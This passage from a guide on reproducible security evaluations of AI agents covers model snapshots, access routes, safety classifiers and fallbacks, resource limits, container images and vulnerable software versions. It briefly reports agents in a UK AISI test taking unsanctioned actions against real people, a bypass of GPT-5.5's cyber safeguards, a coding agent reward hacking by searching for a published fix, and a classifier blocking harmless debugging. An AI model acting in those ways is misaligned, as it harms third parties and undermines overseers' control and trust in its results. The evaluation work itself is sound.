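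Some services also accept a seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, and return a `system_fingerprint`, which identifies the backend configuration. OpenAI cautions that responses can still differ when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which offers the same feature on Azure, adds that longer outputs are generally less deterministic, which is a particular problem for agents. The fingerprint is worth saving because a new value reveals a backend change that the model name doesn't show. The fingerprint may be missing, as users complained in the forum thread *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, and recording "none returned" in that case shows that the evaluator checked for it.

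### Recording an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, evaluators can keep the model itself, so the record should let another team confirm that it has the same files and runs them in the same way. "Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit, run locally" does not. Again with invented values, a good entry would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Repository and commit | `meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct`, with the full commit hash |
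| Weight files | SHA-256 hash of every file, original and converted |
| Quantisation | 4-bit, method Q4_K_M; conversion command attached |
| Chat template | Copy of the template in use, with its hash |
| Inference engine | llama.cpp, with commit hash and full launch command |
| Sampling and limits | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seeds 1–10; 32,768-token context, 4,096-token output |

If someone has converted the weights, the entry needs file hashes as well as a commit, because the original commit does not describe the converted copy. The entry should also name the quantisation method, since there are several ways to store weights in four bits. Evertz and colleagues also recommend documenting any fine-tuning (further training of the published weights).

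A chat template turns a conversation into the single stretch of text that the model reads, with markers showing which parts came from the system prompt, the user and the tools. It matters for prompt injection because a faulty template could present a retrieved email as if the user had written it. Some inference engines supply their own template, so evaluators should save the one used during the run instead of assuming that it came from the repository.

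### Detecting unannounced changes

Evaluators can check a hosted model for unannounced changes by sending it the same probe prompts before, during and after a test. A single different answer is weak evidence of a change, because answers vary even when the model stays the same. Evaluators therefore need to compare statistically how often each answer appears over many calls.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects changes to a model using the log probabilities that some services return, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. These values also fluctuate between identical calls, so the method repeats each call and applies a statistical test to the results. In controlled experiments, a one-token prompt with a one-token reply was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. But many services do not return log probabilities, and neither does GPT-6 Astra.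 *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between possible next tokens, because a small change to the model can alter which token it favors, and then tracks how often each token appears. The paper reports accuracy comparable to log-probability methods, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses output alone.

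Both methods compare a service with its own past, so they cannot show that it was serving the right model at the start. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats that as a separate problem. The auditor has to decide whether the service's actual distribution over replies, P_actual(y|x), equals the advertised model's distribution, P_spec(y|x), for every prompt x. If the advertised model is open-weight, the auditor can run it locally for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this by ranking each reply from the service among locally generated ones. If the models match, the reply should be equally likely to land at any rank.

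Honest providers complicate such tests, because they choose different temperatures, penalties for repetition and default system prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The auditor gives each reply a score under the advertised model:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t measures how improbable the t-th token was, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of that measure over tokens drawn from the model at that point. The sums run over all tokens in the reply, and a typical reply scores near zero. The auditor then finds the temperature that brings the total score of the whole batch closest to zero, which compensates for settings that affect every reply. Next, the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the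 auditor simulates honest batches under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each and uses the highest.

The researchers tested 26 ordinary services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. To measure detection, they mixed replies from other models with locally generated replies from the advertised one. The detection rates below are for 200 requests, of which a substitute answered about 10%:

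| Advertised model → substitute | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it → Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and test setting. Doubling the number of requests did not improve the worst result, which is in the last row. *API-TAIL* also reports that the rank-based test caught none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on, although the comparison used *API-TAIL*'s own adaptation of that test. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so an evaluator who uses a hosted open-weight model has little reason to skip it.

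A pass is still weak evidence that a security score will stay the same. *API-TAIL* is designed to tolerate differences in system prompts, sampling settings and some levels of precision, any of which might change how an agent responds to an attack. Tests of this kind also require the model's weights, so auditors can't use them on closed models. Probes repeated over time work on closed models, but text probes would probably have missed the image fault in GPT-6 Sol, and short ones may miss changes that appear only after many tool calls. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual audit prompts and send them to the correct model, a risk noted in the rank-based paper. Probes may also detect a change in output that has no effect on security. Evaluators can reduce both problems by including a few of their own security tasks among the probes.

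### When a provider retires the model

Others can call a recorded snapshot only while a provider still offers it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 and o3 would shut down on December 11. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, announcing on October 14, 2026 that they would shut down on January 14, 2027. GPT-4o mini was one of the two models in the *LLMail-Inject* contest, so the contest's runs with that model cannot be repeated through the standard API after that date.

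Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. It also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, such as September 22, 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. These dates can help evaluators choose a model for a long study.

Cloud resellers may retire models on a different schedule from the developer's. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set May 1 as the end date for Claude Opus 4, more than six weeks before Anthropic retired it on its own platform. DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice before removing a model, though it may adjust this for commercial models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A product can also lose a model before the API does. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to developers, so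 tests run in ChatGPT became unrepeatable almost a year before tests run through the API.

Evaluators should use the notice period to run any repeats they still need, including side-by-side runs with the model's likely successor. After the shutdown, they can look for a cloud service that still offers the snapshot, or ask OpenAI about dedicated capacity, which it says may be available in some cases. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but acknowledges that researchers lose access in the meantime. If evaluators can't get access to the old model, they can only re-grade the saved transcripts or repeat the test with another model.

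A more dependable precaution is to run the same evaluation on an open-weight reference model from the start and keep the model's files. Suppose that a year later, the provider has retired the hosted agent's original model snapshot and the agent's attack success rate has risen from 10% to 25%. If the reference model's rate is unchanged in the new set-up, the harness, environment, attacks and grader are less likely to explain the rise. If it has risen too, one of those components has probably changed.

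The reference model cannot stand in for the hosted one. Evertz and colleagues found that kind of unjustified generalisation in almost half of the papers they reviewed. The reference model may also be too weak. If nearly every attack succeeds against it, its score has little room to rise, and a capability test that it always fails cannot be used to detect that the tasks have become harder. A harness update may affect only the hosted model, for example by changing how that provider's tool calls are formatted. The reference model also has to run from saved files, because hosts withdraw open-weight models too. Snowflake, for example, scheduled OpenAI's two open-weight models for removal on the same day as Claude Opus 4.

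## Recording how the model was reached

Two teams can request the same model snapshot and still test different systems, because the software between them and the model may screen, rewrite or redirect requests and answers. The record therefore has to cover this access path as well as the model.

### One request, there and back

After a coding agent reads a file that contains an injected instruction, its harness puts the conversation, tool definitions and settings into a request. A client library sends the request and may retry it if the call fails. The request may then pass through a proxy, such as a company gateway that removes private data, and a router, which picks one of several providers that offer the model. Either can add to the system prompt, drop a setting or translate the request into another format. A proxy can also store answers and reuse them. If it returns the same stored answer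 to ten identical attack attempts, the evaluator counts a single sample ten times.

At the provider, a classifier may screen the request. The server then shortens the input if it is too long and runs the model at the numerical precision the provider has chosen. Shortening the input, like summarizing it in the harness, can remove the injected instruction or the flaw that the agent is supposed to find. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens, which they describe as a common limit, and 29% are longer than 1,024. Current hosted models accept far more, but the history of a long agent run can still reach their limits.

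A classifier may cut off the model's response before all of it reaches the harness. The server also has to pick out the tool calls in the model's output. If it misreads one, the harness receives ordinary text and no tool runs, so the grader may record that the agent resisted an instruction it had tried to obey. In the Lasso study, a similar fault in translating between message formats ended Kimi K2.6's attacks early.

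### Six routes compared

| Route | Who can alter requests and answers | What the evaluator may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Local server | The evaluator | Nothing, if the server logs its input and output |
| Developer's interface | The model's developer | Classifier rules, hidden reasoning |
| Cloud reseller | The developer and the reseller | Which of the developer's features and filters apply |
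| Router | The router and the provider it selects | Which provider answered, and with what settings |
| Proxy | Whoever runs the proxy | Rewritten requests, stored answers |
| Consumer app | The app's maker | System prompt, changes of model, most settings |

Serving the model locally gives the evaluator the most control, but it requires an open-weight model, and the evaluator can still choose the wrong chat template or tool-call parser.

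A reseller may not support every feature of the developer's own interface. Anthropic, for example, lets customers name fallback models that answer when a classifier declines a request. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, ignores this setting on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and gives a warning, according to *Fallbacks* in the tool's documentation. The same test command could therefore return a fallback model's answer through Anthropic's own interface but a refusal through one of these clouds.

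Consumer apps are the hardest to document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A test run in the app therefore measures the model and those instructions together.

### Where a refusal comes from

When an agent declines to carry out an injected instruction, the refusal may have come from the driving model, a separate classifier or a substitute model. If the driving model refused, the result is likely to hold on other routes to the same model. If the classifier refused, customers whose access doesn't include it don't have that protection. If a substitute model refused, the run gives no evidence about whether the original model would have refused.

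According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier block on the company's recent models arrives as a successful response with the stop reason `refusal`. The content may be empty, so a harness that checks only for errors could treat the block as an ordinary blank answer. A resistance test would then count a failed attack, and a capability test would count a failed task. UK AISI warns that the resulting zero looks the same as a genuine failure. Inspect has a setting, `fail_on_refusal`, that turns such cases into errors.

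The model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason as a classifier's block, but Anthropic also returns a category that identifies the classifier responsible for a block. Evaluators can use the category to find blocks unrelated to the attack. For example, one classifier looks for requests to reproduce the model's private reasoning, and a tool definition with a field named "reasoning" can trigger it. An evaluator who saw only the refusals might mistake this harness fault for caution about security.

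Fallback fills in the missing answers but combines two models' answers in one score. In the default mode, Anthropic selects the substitute based on the refusal's category. If the substitute has reached its rate limit, the customer gets the refusal, so whether an attack receives an answer might depend on how busy the service is. Anthropic also remembers for about an hour which model served a conversation and sends later turns straight to that model. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a hash of its earlier content, so a repeat with an identical opening might start on the substitute too.

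Whether an answer is streamed or returned all at once can also affect the result. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the substitute model continues from the text already written, whereas without streaming it answers without being given that text.

OpenAI also combines several safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it and later detection of misuse. It can make GPT-6 Astra itself refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two evaluators could therefore send identical requests and get different results because OpenAI has flagged one of the evaluators.

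### Which configuration a score describes

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced one set of model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted users. Anthropic's published cyber capability scores are for Mythos 5.1, called through the API with safeguards off. In one test, it produced working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials.

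That figure does not apply to Fable 5.1, whose classifiers fired consistently in all the cyber capability tests Anthropic tried. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so Anthropic judges Fable 5.1's cyber performance to be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and gives no separate scores. Anthropic also cautions that its results on ExploitBench, another exploit-writing test, may not be comparable with leaderboard entries that others produced with safeguards on.

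The benchmarking company Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on and with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Its report, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), shows that 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench involved a fallback. The score was 22.90% with the fallbacks' help and 10.69% when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures. Neither score measures Fable 5.1 alone. The second implies that it solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled by itself, or 42%, but those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest because the classifiers determined which ones they were.

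How often fallback occurs in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it occurs in a security test. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. On SRE Bench, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 74%.

Some leaderboards include the substitute's answers in the main score. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Artificial Analysis did this for Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on 9% of tasks. Its later entry "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)" covers Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort and any model that answered in its place. Readers also need to know which model substituted and what share of the answers it gave, which the label does not show.

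Evaluators sometimes have safeguards turned off on purpose. For a cyber test that began in July 2026, UK AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying capability, as OpenAI confirms. UK AISI also gave the agents live internet access. It later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Two of these actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Because its cyber classifiers were off, the results cannot show how often the model would act this way with them on.

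Providers can also change a filter without renaming the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and later re-released it with an additional cyber classifier. The evaluation company Mercor then found that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, had dropped by about 10 points to 54.8%. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, almost all of the drop came from debugging with system logs and similar data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model's score on a professional-services benchmark barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. This fits Mercor's explanation that the classifier was blocking harmless debugging requests, though Mercor compared two releases rather than the same release with and without the classifier.

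A test of safeguards can go out of date in the same way. UK AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI responded with several updates. The Decoder reports that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because of a fault in OpenAI's setup of the deployed version. The finding therefore applies to the safeguards as they were before the updates.

### Providers of the same open-weight model

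The route to a model can change its score even when no classifier intervenes. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI sent GPQA-Diamond's 198 science questions to several open-weight models through different providers, averaging four runs for each pairing of model and provider. Every model's score differed between providers, though the size of the difference varied.

Many of the causes were mundane. Some providers returned rate-limit errors, others sent empty or incomplete answers, and a few imposed lower output limits than they advertised. In one case, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort from the router OpenRouter, so GPT-OSS performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3.

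Epoch retried failed calls up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so its comparison measures the reliability of each service as well as the quality of its answers. On its leaderboard, Epoch normally clears such errors before reporting a score. With only 198 questions, small gaps between providers could be due to chance, and providers may since have fixed some of these faults. The study is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of which provider to use today.

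The interface can affect scores even when the developer hosts the model. MiniMax reported, according to Epoch, that its model's score on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between MiniMax's own interface and the widely used Chat Completions format. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from using its newer Responses API.

None of these was a security test, but in a security test the same faults could lower a capability score or make an agent look more resistant to attack, as other malfunctions do.

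### When the provider manages the context

How a harness handles earlier steps can greatly affect a model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

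The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, maximum for the first and high for the second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at equal effort too:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap remains large at every effort level, so the difference in effort doesn't explain it. Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it. But comparing scores across the two columns is an error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness.

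OpenAI had already tested the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

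An agent in a long security test could be just as sensitive to these settings, since it may need to remember a password or an injected instruction it came across many steps earlier. If the provider preserves reasoning that the evaluator cannot read, the saved transcript is also missing part of the model's context.

### What to log and how to check it

Some of these fields stay the same throughout a run, but logging them with every request will reveal any unexpected change.

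| Field | What to save for each request |
|---|---|
| Route | Interface and API version, client library version, each proxy or router, and the provider that answered |
| Account | Account or project label, access programme, any known risk flag |
| Safeguards | On, off or unknown for each filter, and who set it |
| Model | Name requested, name returned, permitted fallbacks |
| Content | Request as it left the evaluator's control; raw response before tool-call parsing |
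| Outcome | Stop reason, refusal category, every model attempted |
| Context | Input and output tokens, limits, any shortening or retained reasoning |
| Delivery | Time, request ID, streaming, stored answers, errors and retries |

The raw response is worth keeping because tools may discard part of it. UK AISI states in Inspect's documentation that the refusal category is unavailable once a fallback has answered, but Anthropic's documented response format includes it. Anyone publishing the logs should first remove API keys and other credentials.

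A short check can catch most of the problems described above:

1. Send a harmless request by the planned route and compare the returned model name with the one requested.
2. Send the same hard question several times at low and at high reasoning effort. If token use doesn't differ, an intermediary may have dropped the setting.
3. Put a code word at the start of an input as long as any the test will need, and ask for it back. A wrong answer may mean that something on the path has shortened the input.
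4. Send a harmless security request that the classifier blocked in a pilot run, and confirm that the response fits the intended safeguards.
5. After the test, count the answers from each model. On Anthropic's interface, this means looking for `fallback_message` in the usage data, because later turns that go straight to the substitute have no marker in the answer itself.

The returned model name is only the provider's claim about which model answered. For a hosted open-weight model, evaluators can also run one of the statistical audits described earlier. If substitute models answered some of the tasks in a capability test, the evaluator should publish the score with their answers included, the score with those tasks counted as failures, and the number of tasks affected. In a test of resistance to attacks, the evaluator should count blocked and substituted runs separately from failed attacks,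 because combining them could overstate the resistance of the model driving the agent.

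## Fixing the hardware, software versions and network

### Two machines

The access path carries the agent's requests to the model. The commands that the model sends back run on a separate tool machine, where they compile code, open files and contact servers. A slow model server affects the score by using up the time allowed for a task, while a small or crowded tool machine can affect it by killing the agent's programs before they finish.

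*SkillEffect* (2026), which tests ways to keep agents' tools within a memory limit, describes the machine that ran the tools separately from the one that ran the models. The tools ran on a MacBook Air with 10 processor cores and 16 GiB of memory, inside a Linux virtual machine with four virtual processors. Each container had two virtual processors, a stated memory limit, a limit of 256 processes and no swap (disk space used as extra memory). The models ran on a server with an 80 GB graphics processor. A record that gave only the graphics processor would have omitted the machine where the memory limits applied.

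| Item | Machine that runs the model | Machine on which the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Model and number of cores | Model, architecture, clock speed, cores allowed per run |
| Memory | On the accelerator and on the host | Guaranteed amount, kill limit, swap |
| Accelerator | Type, number, driver version | Type and number, or "none" |
| Operating system | Version and kernel | Host's kernel and the kernel the agent sees |
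| Virtualisation | Container or virtual machine, if any | Product and version |
| Concurrency | Simultaneous requests, rate limits | Runs per machine, shared or reserved cores |
| Time limits | Timeout for each model call | Timeout for each command and for the whole task |

Evaluators using a hosted model can see almost nothing in the middle column. They should record the items they can't see as "not visible" and log the response time of every call.

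Clock speed is in the table because two processors with the same number of cores can do different amounts of work in an hour. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that the delay on the agent's side depended most on core frequency and hardly at all on memory bandwidth, at least for a single agent with the processor to itself. Agents running at the same time also compete for shared resources. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), which tested more than 20 models on coding benchmarks, notes that several tasks on one machine share its network bandwidth. Downloads then take longer, which leaves the agent less time to work.

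A limit on turns is less sensitive to hardware than a limit on hours. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, allows 300 turns per run and records elapsed time only as a diagnostic. Lee and Brumley cite another exploit benchmark in which some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. Hardware can still affect results under a turn limit, because a slow machine can make a single command exceed its timeout. The record should therefore also include the rule for scoring timeouts.

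### How memory limits change a score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on resource limits. When the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with a recommended amount of processor capacity and memory, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

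The cause was how Anthropic enforced the recommendations. Container software has two memory settings: a guaranteed allocation, which it reserves in advance, and a kill limit, at which it stops the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard used a service that let containers temporarily exceed that amount. Such spikes are normal for agents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) recorded changes in memory use of up to 2.9 GB within one second, and 98.5% of the bursts came during tool calls, such as running tests or installing packages.

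Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource configurations, from strictly enforced limits to no limits.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Up to about 2 points higher, within noise |
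| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to about three times the specification, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the specification and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4, because the agents were now solving tasks with methods that were impossible with the smaller allocations.

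For example, in one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other agents write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in library and need far less memory. Tight limits therefore favour economical methods, while generous limits also reward good use of heavy tools. Both are reasonable to measure, but they are different tests.

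The 6-point gap between the extremes is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). The evidence for a flat range below the threshold is weaker. Anthropic did not detect a difference between strict limits and three times the specification (p = 0.40), but a small one could still exist. The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied, and Anthropic had not rigorously tested other developers' models.

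The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A smaller effect is expected because these tasks need less memory.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification met this condition. Until benchmarks standardise these settings, Anthropic advises treating leaderboard differences below 3 points sceptically unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

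*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* independently reports higher scores on the same benchmark too, with a gain of about 5 to 10 points when both the time and memory limits were removed. Individual models varied more than that, from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2. Removing the limits can therefore change which model scores higher. GPT-5.2-codex scored 68.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 62.7% with the limits, but they scored 73.7% and 74.6% without them.

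### What carries over to security tasks

All of these are coding tests, and the threshold of three times the specification comes from one benchmark. The mechanism should also apply to many tests of offensive and defensive capability, because agents in those tests also compile software, run debuggers and search large files. In *ExploitBench*, for example, an agent can rebuild an entire JavaScript engine with its own diagnostic code. An agent that tries thousands of malformed inputs or guesses passwords would gain directly from more processor time. Some exploits also depend on two operations happening in a particular order, so the number of cores and the load on the machine could determine whether they work.

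The effect is probably smaller in tests of resistance to prompt injection, since reading an email or a calendar takes little memory. But like other malfunctions, it can still make the agent look more secure than it is, because the agent may never reach the malicious instruction if its container is killed first. Evaluators can check whether this matters for their own test by running a sample of tasks at the guaranteed allocation and at several times that amount, and comparing the scores and the number of killed containers.

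Evaluators also need a rule for containers that stop before a run finishes. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimisation, excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure or cancelled infrastructure, but scores those in which the agent itself used too much memory. The same rule would suit a security test, provided the record gives the number of runs in each group.

### Tags, digests and saved copies

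Evaluators usually distribute the software in an agent's environment as a container image. The publisher can attach a tag such as `ubuntu:24.04` to a new image after a security update. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so it changes whenever the contents change. According to Docker's *Image digests*, pulling an image by digest guarantees that the user gets the same image each time.

Even a digest can be ambiguous if the image supports several processor architectures. The tag then points to a list, which has its own digest and points to a separate image for each architecture. Two teams could record the same list digest but run different programs, one on an Intel server and the other on an ARM laptop. This matters for attacks that corrupt memory, because they often depend on the processor's instructions and on how the program arranges its data. The record should therefore give the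 digest of the architecture-specific image that the evaluator ran.

A digest identifies an image but does not preserve it. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, looked for 3,620 images that software projects had published in 2023, and 2,079 of them were no longer available. Rebuilding an image from its Dockerfile, which lists the installation steps, can fail or install different package versions. Malka and colleagues repeated 5,298 builds that had worked less than two years earlier, in 2023, and only 72% succeeded. In half of the rebuilt images that they could compare with the originals, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

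In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) found a similar problem in a sample of 2,000 repositories with a Dockerfile. Only 56% produced an image, and just 2.7% of those were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt. Most evaluations don't need that level of precision, since a different timestamp in a log file rarely affects an agent, but a changed package version can. The projects in both samples are ordinary software, and evaluators who take more care should do better, but a Dockerfile alone is a poor substitute for a saved image.

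The recipe is still worth keeping, because people can read and modify it more easily than an image. To make it more dependable, evaluators can add a lock file, which lists the exact version of every library and usually a hash of each download. They can also install packages from a mirror (a copy of a package archive) fixed at one date. Lee and Brumley, for example, specify their Debian base image by digest, install system packages from Debian's archive as it stood on a set date, and fix the JavaScript engine's own dependencies to the date of the original experiment.

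Malka and colleagues found that following common advice such as pinning versions explained little of the difference between images that rebuilt well and those that did not. They still recommend pinning, though not as a guarantee. They also suggest considering tools such as Nix, which builds software from a complete description of its dependencies. All three researchers worked on a Nix-based framework for security research, so they have a stake in that suggestion, but the rebuild figures do not depend on it.

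Containers use the kernel, the core of the operating system, of the machine they run on, so recording an image and its digest does not fix the kernel version. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, started five sandbox products on one Linux host. The one based on ordinary containers showed the host's kernel, version 6.8.0. Three that use small virtual machines showed kernels between 6.1 and 6.12, and gVisor, which imitates a kernel in software, reported version 4.19. If a task asks the agent to exploit a kernel flaw, moving the same image to another host or sandbox can change the result.

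### The version that contains the flaw

Ordinary software projects benefit from security updates, but a security benchmark may depend on an unpatched program. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that lets an attacker read a server's memory, affects versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f and is fixed in 1.0.1g. If the build recipe specifies the newest 1.0.1 release, a rebuild could install a fixed version, and an agent that exploited the server last year would now fail, even though neither the model nor the harness had changed. If the task were to find the flaw, the grader might mark a correct report of "no flaw" as wrong.

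A software version number doesn't always show which security fixes are installed, because Linux distributions often add a fix to an older release without adopting the developer's new version number. The record should therefore include the distribution's full package version or a hash of the source code.

Something similar happened in a coding test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The image had been built after jq's developers fixed the bug, so the installed copy worked correctly. When the agent could not reproduce the bug, it inferred that someone had already fixed it and searched for the published fix.

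Installing the right software version may not be enough to make a flaw exploitable. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026), which uses agents to rebuild vulnerable systems, notes that public reports usually give the affected version but omit how the services connect and what must be running for an attack to work. Such omissions make flaws harder to reproduce. In *NICE*, Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which researchers spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory-error flaws and reproduced only 54.9% of them.

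The Heartbleed example in *NICE*, the Nix-based framework mentioned above, shows what a full description involves. It specifies the vulnerable OpenSSL source by hash, opens the server's encrypted port and starts the service. The scenario includes the server, a client that sends a private message and an attacker who tries to read that message from the server's memory. Descriptions in *NICE* can also fix the kernel version, users and network settings. A single command then builds the machines, runs the exploit and checks whether it worked.

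Evaluators can run a similar check before every test, even without *NICE*. For its detection tasks, *BountyBench* (2025) accepts an exploit only if it succeeds on the vulnerable version of a system and fails on a patched one. Running a known exploit against both versions before the agent starts would confirm that the flaw is present and that the exploit depends on it.

Reports also need to give the versions of the agent's own tools. *ReproBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws, names its processor, memory and container system. But it lists the harness, the emulator and the code-analysis tools only as the "latest version", so anyone who follows that description a year later will install different software.

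| Component | Weak entry | More useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | `ubuntu:24.04` | Digest for the platform used, plus a saved copy |
| System packages | "Fully updated" | Archive date and list of installed versions |
| Libraries | Names only | Lock file with hashes |
| Target program | "OpenSSL 1.0.1" | Full version, source hash, build options, configuration |
| Security tools | "Latest version" | Version number or commit for each |

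### Live pages, recorded pages and the clock

An agent that browses the live web faces a slightly different test each day because search results change and pages are edited or disappear. A site's owner might delete the comment that contained the injected instruction. Ordinary software tests can also depend on external websites. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that some SWE-bench Verified tasks fail intermittently because an external website does not respond.

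Recorded pages remove this variation but, like the recorded tool results of *DynamicMCPBench*, they support only the requests that someone anticipated. They suit a prompt-injection test in which the attack sits on a known page, but are less suitable for open-ended research, where the evaluator can't predict which pages a good agent will visit. For open-ended tests, evaluators can let the agent use the live web and save every response with its address and time. This lets them inspect what the agent saw, although a later agent may request pages that weren't saved.

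Evaluators should also record whether the clock ran normally and, if not, what date they set. A test server's security certificate may expire between the original run and the repeat, so the agent sees a warning only in the repeat. Setting the clock back prevents this, but a live site's newer certificate may then appear not to be valid yet. The date can also affect behaviour, since an agent might treat an urgent request differently if the email is two years old.

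Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. The company has not measured the effect, but suggests running public benchmarks at several times of day and on several days.

### Outbound rules

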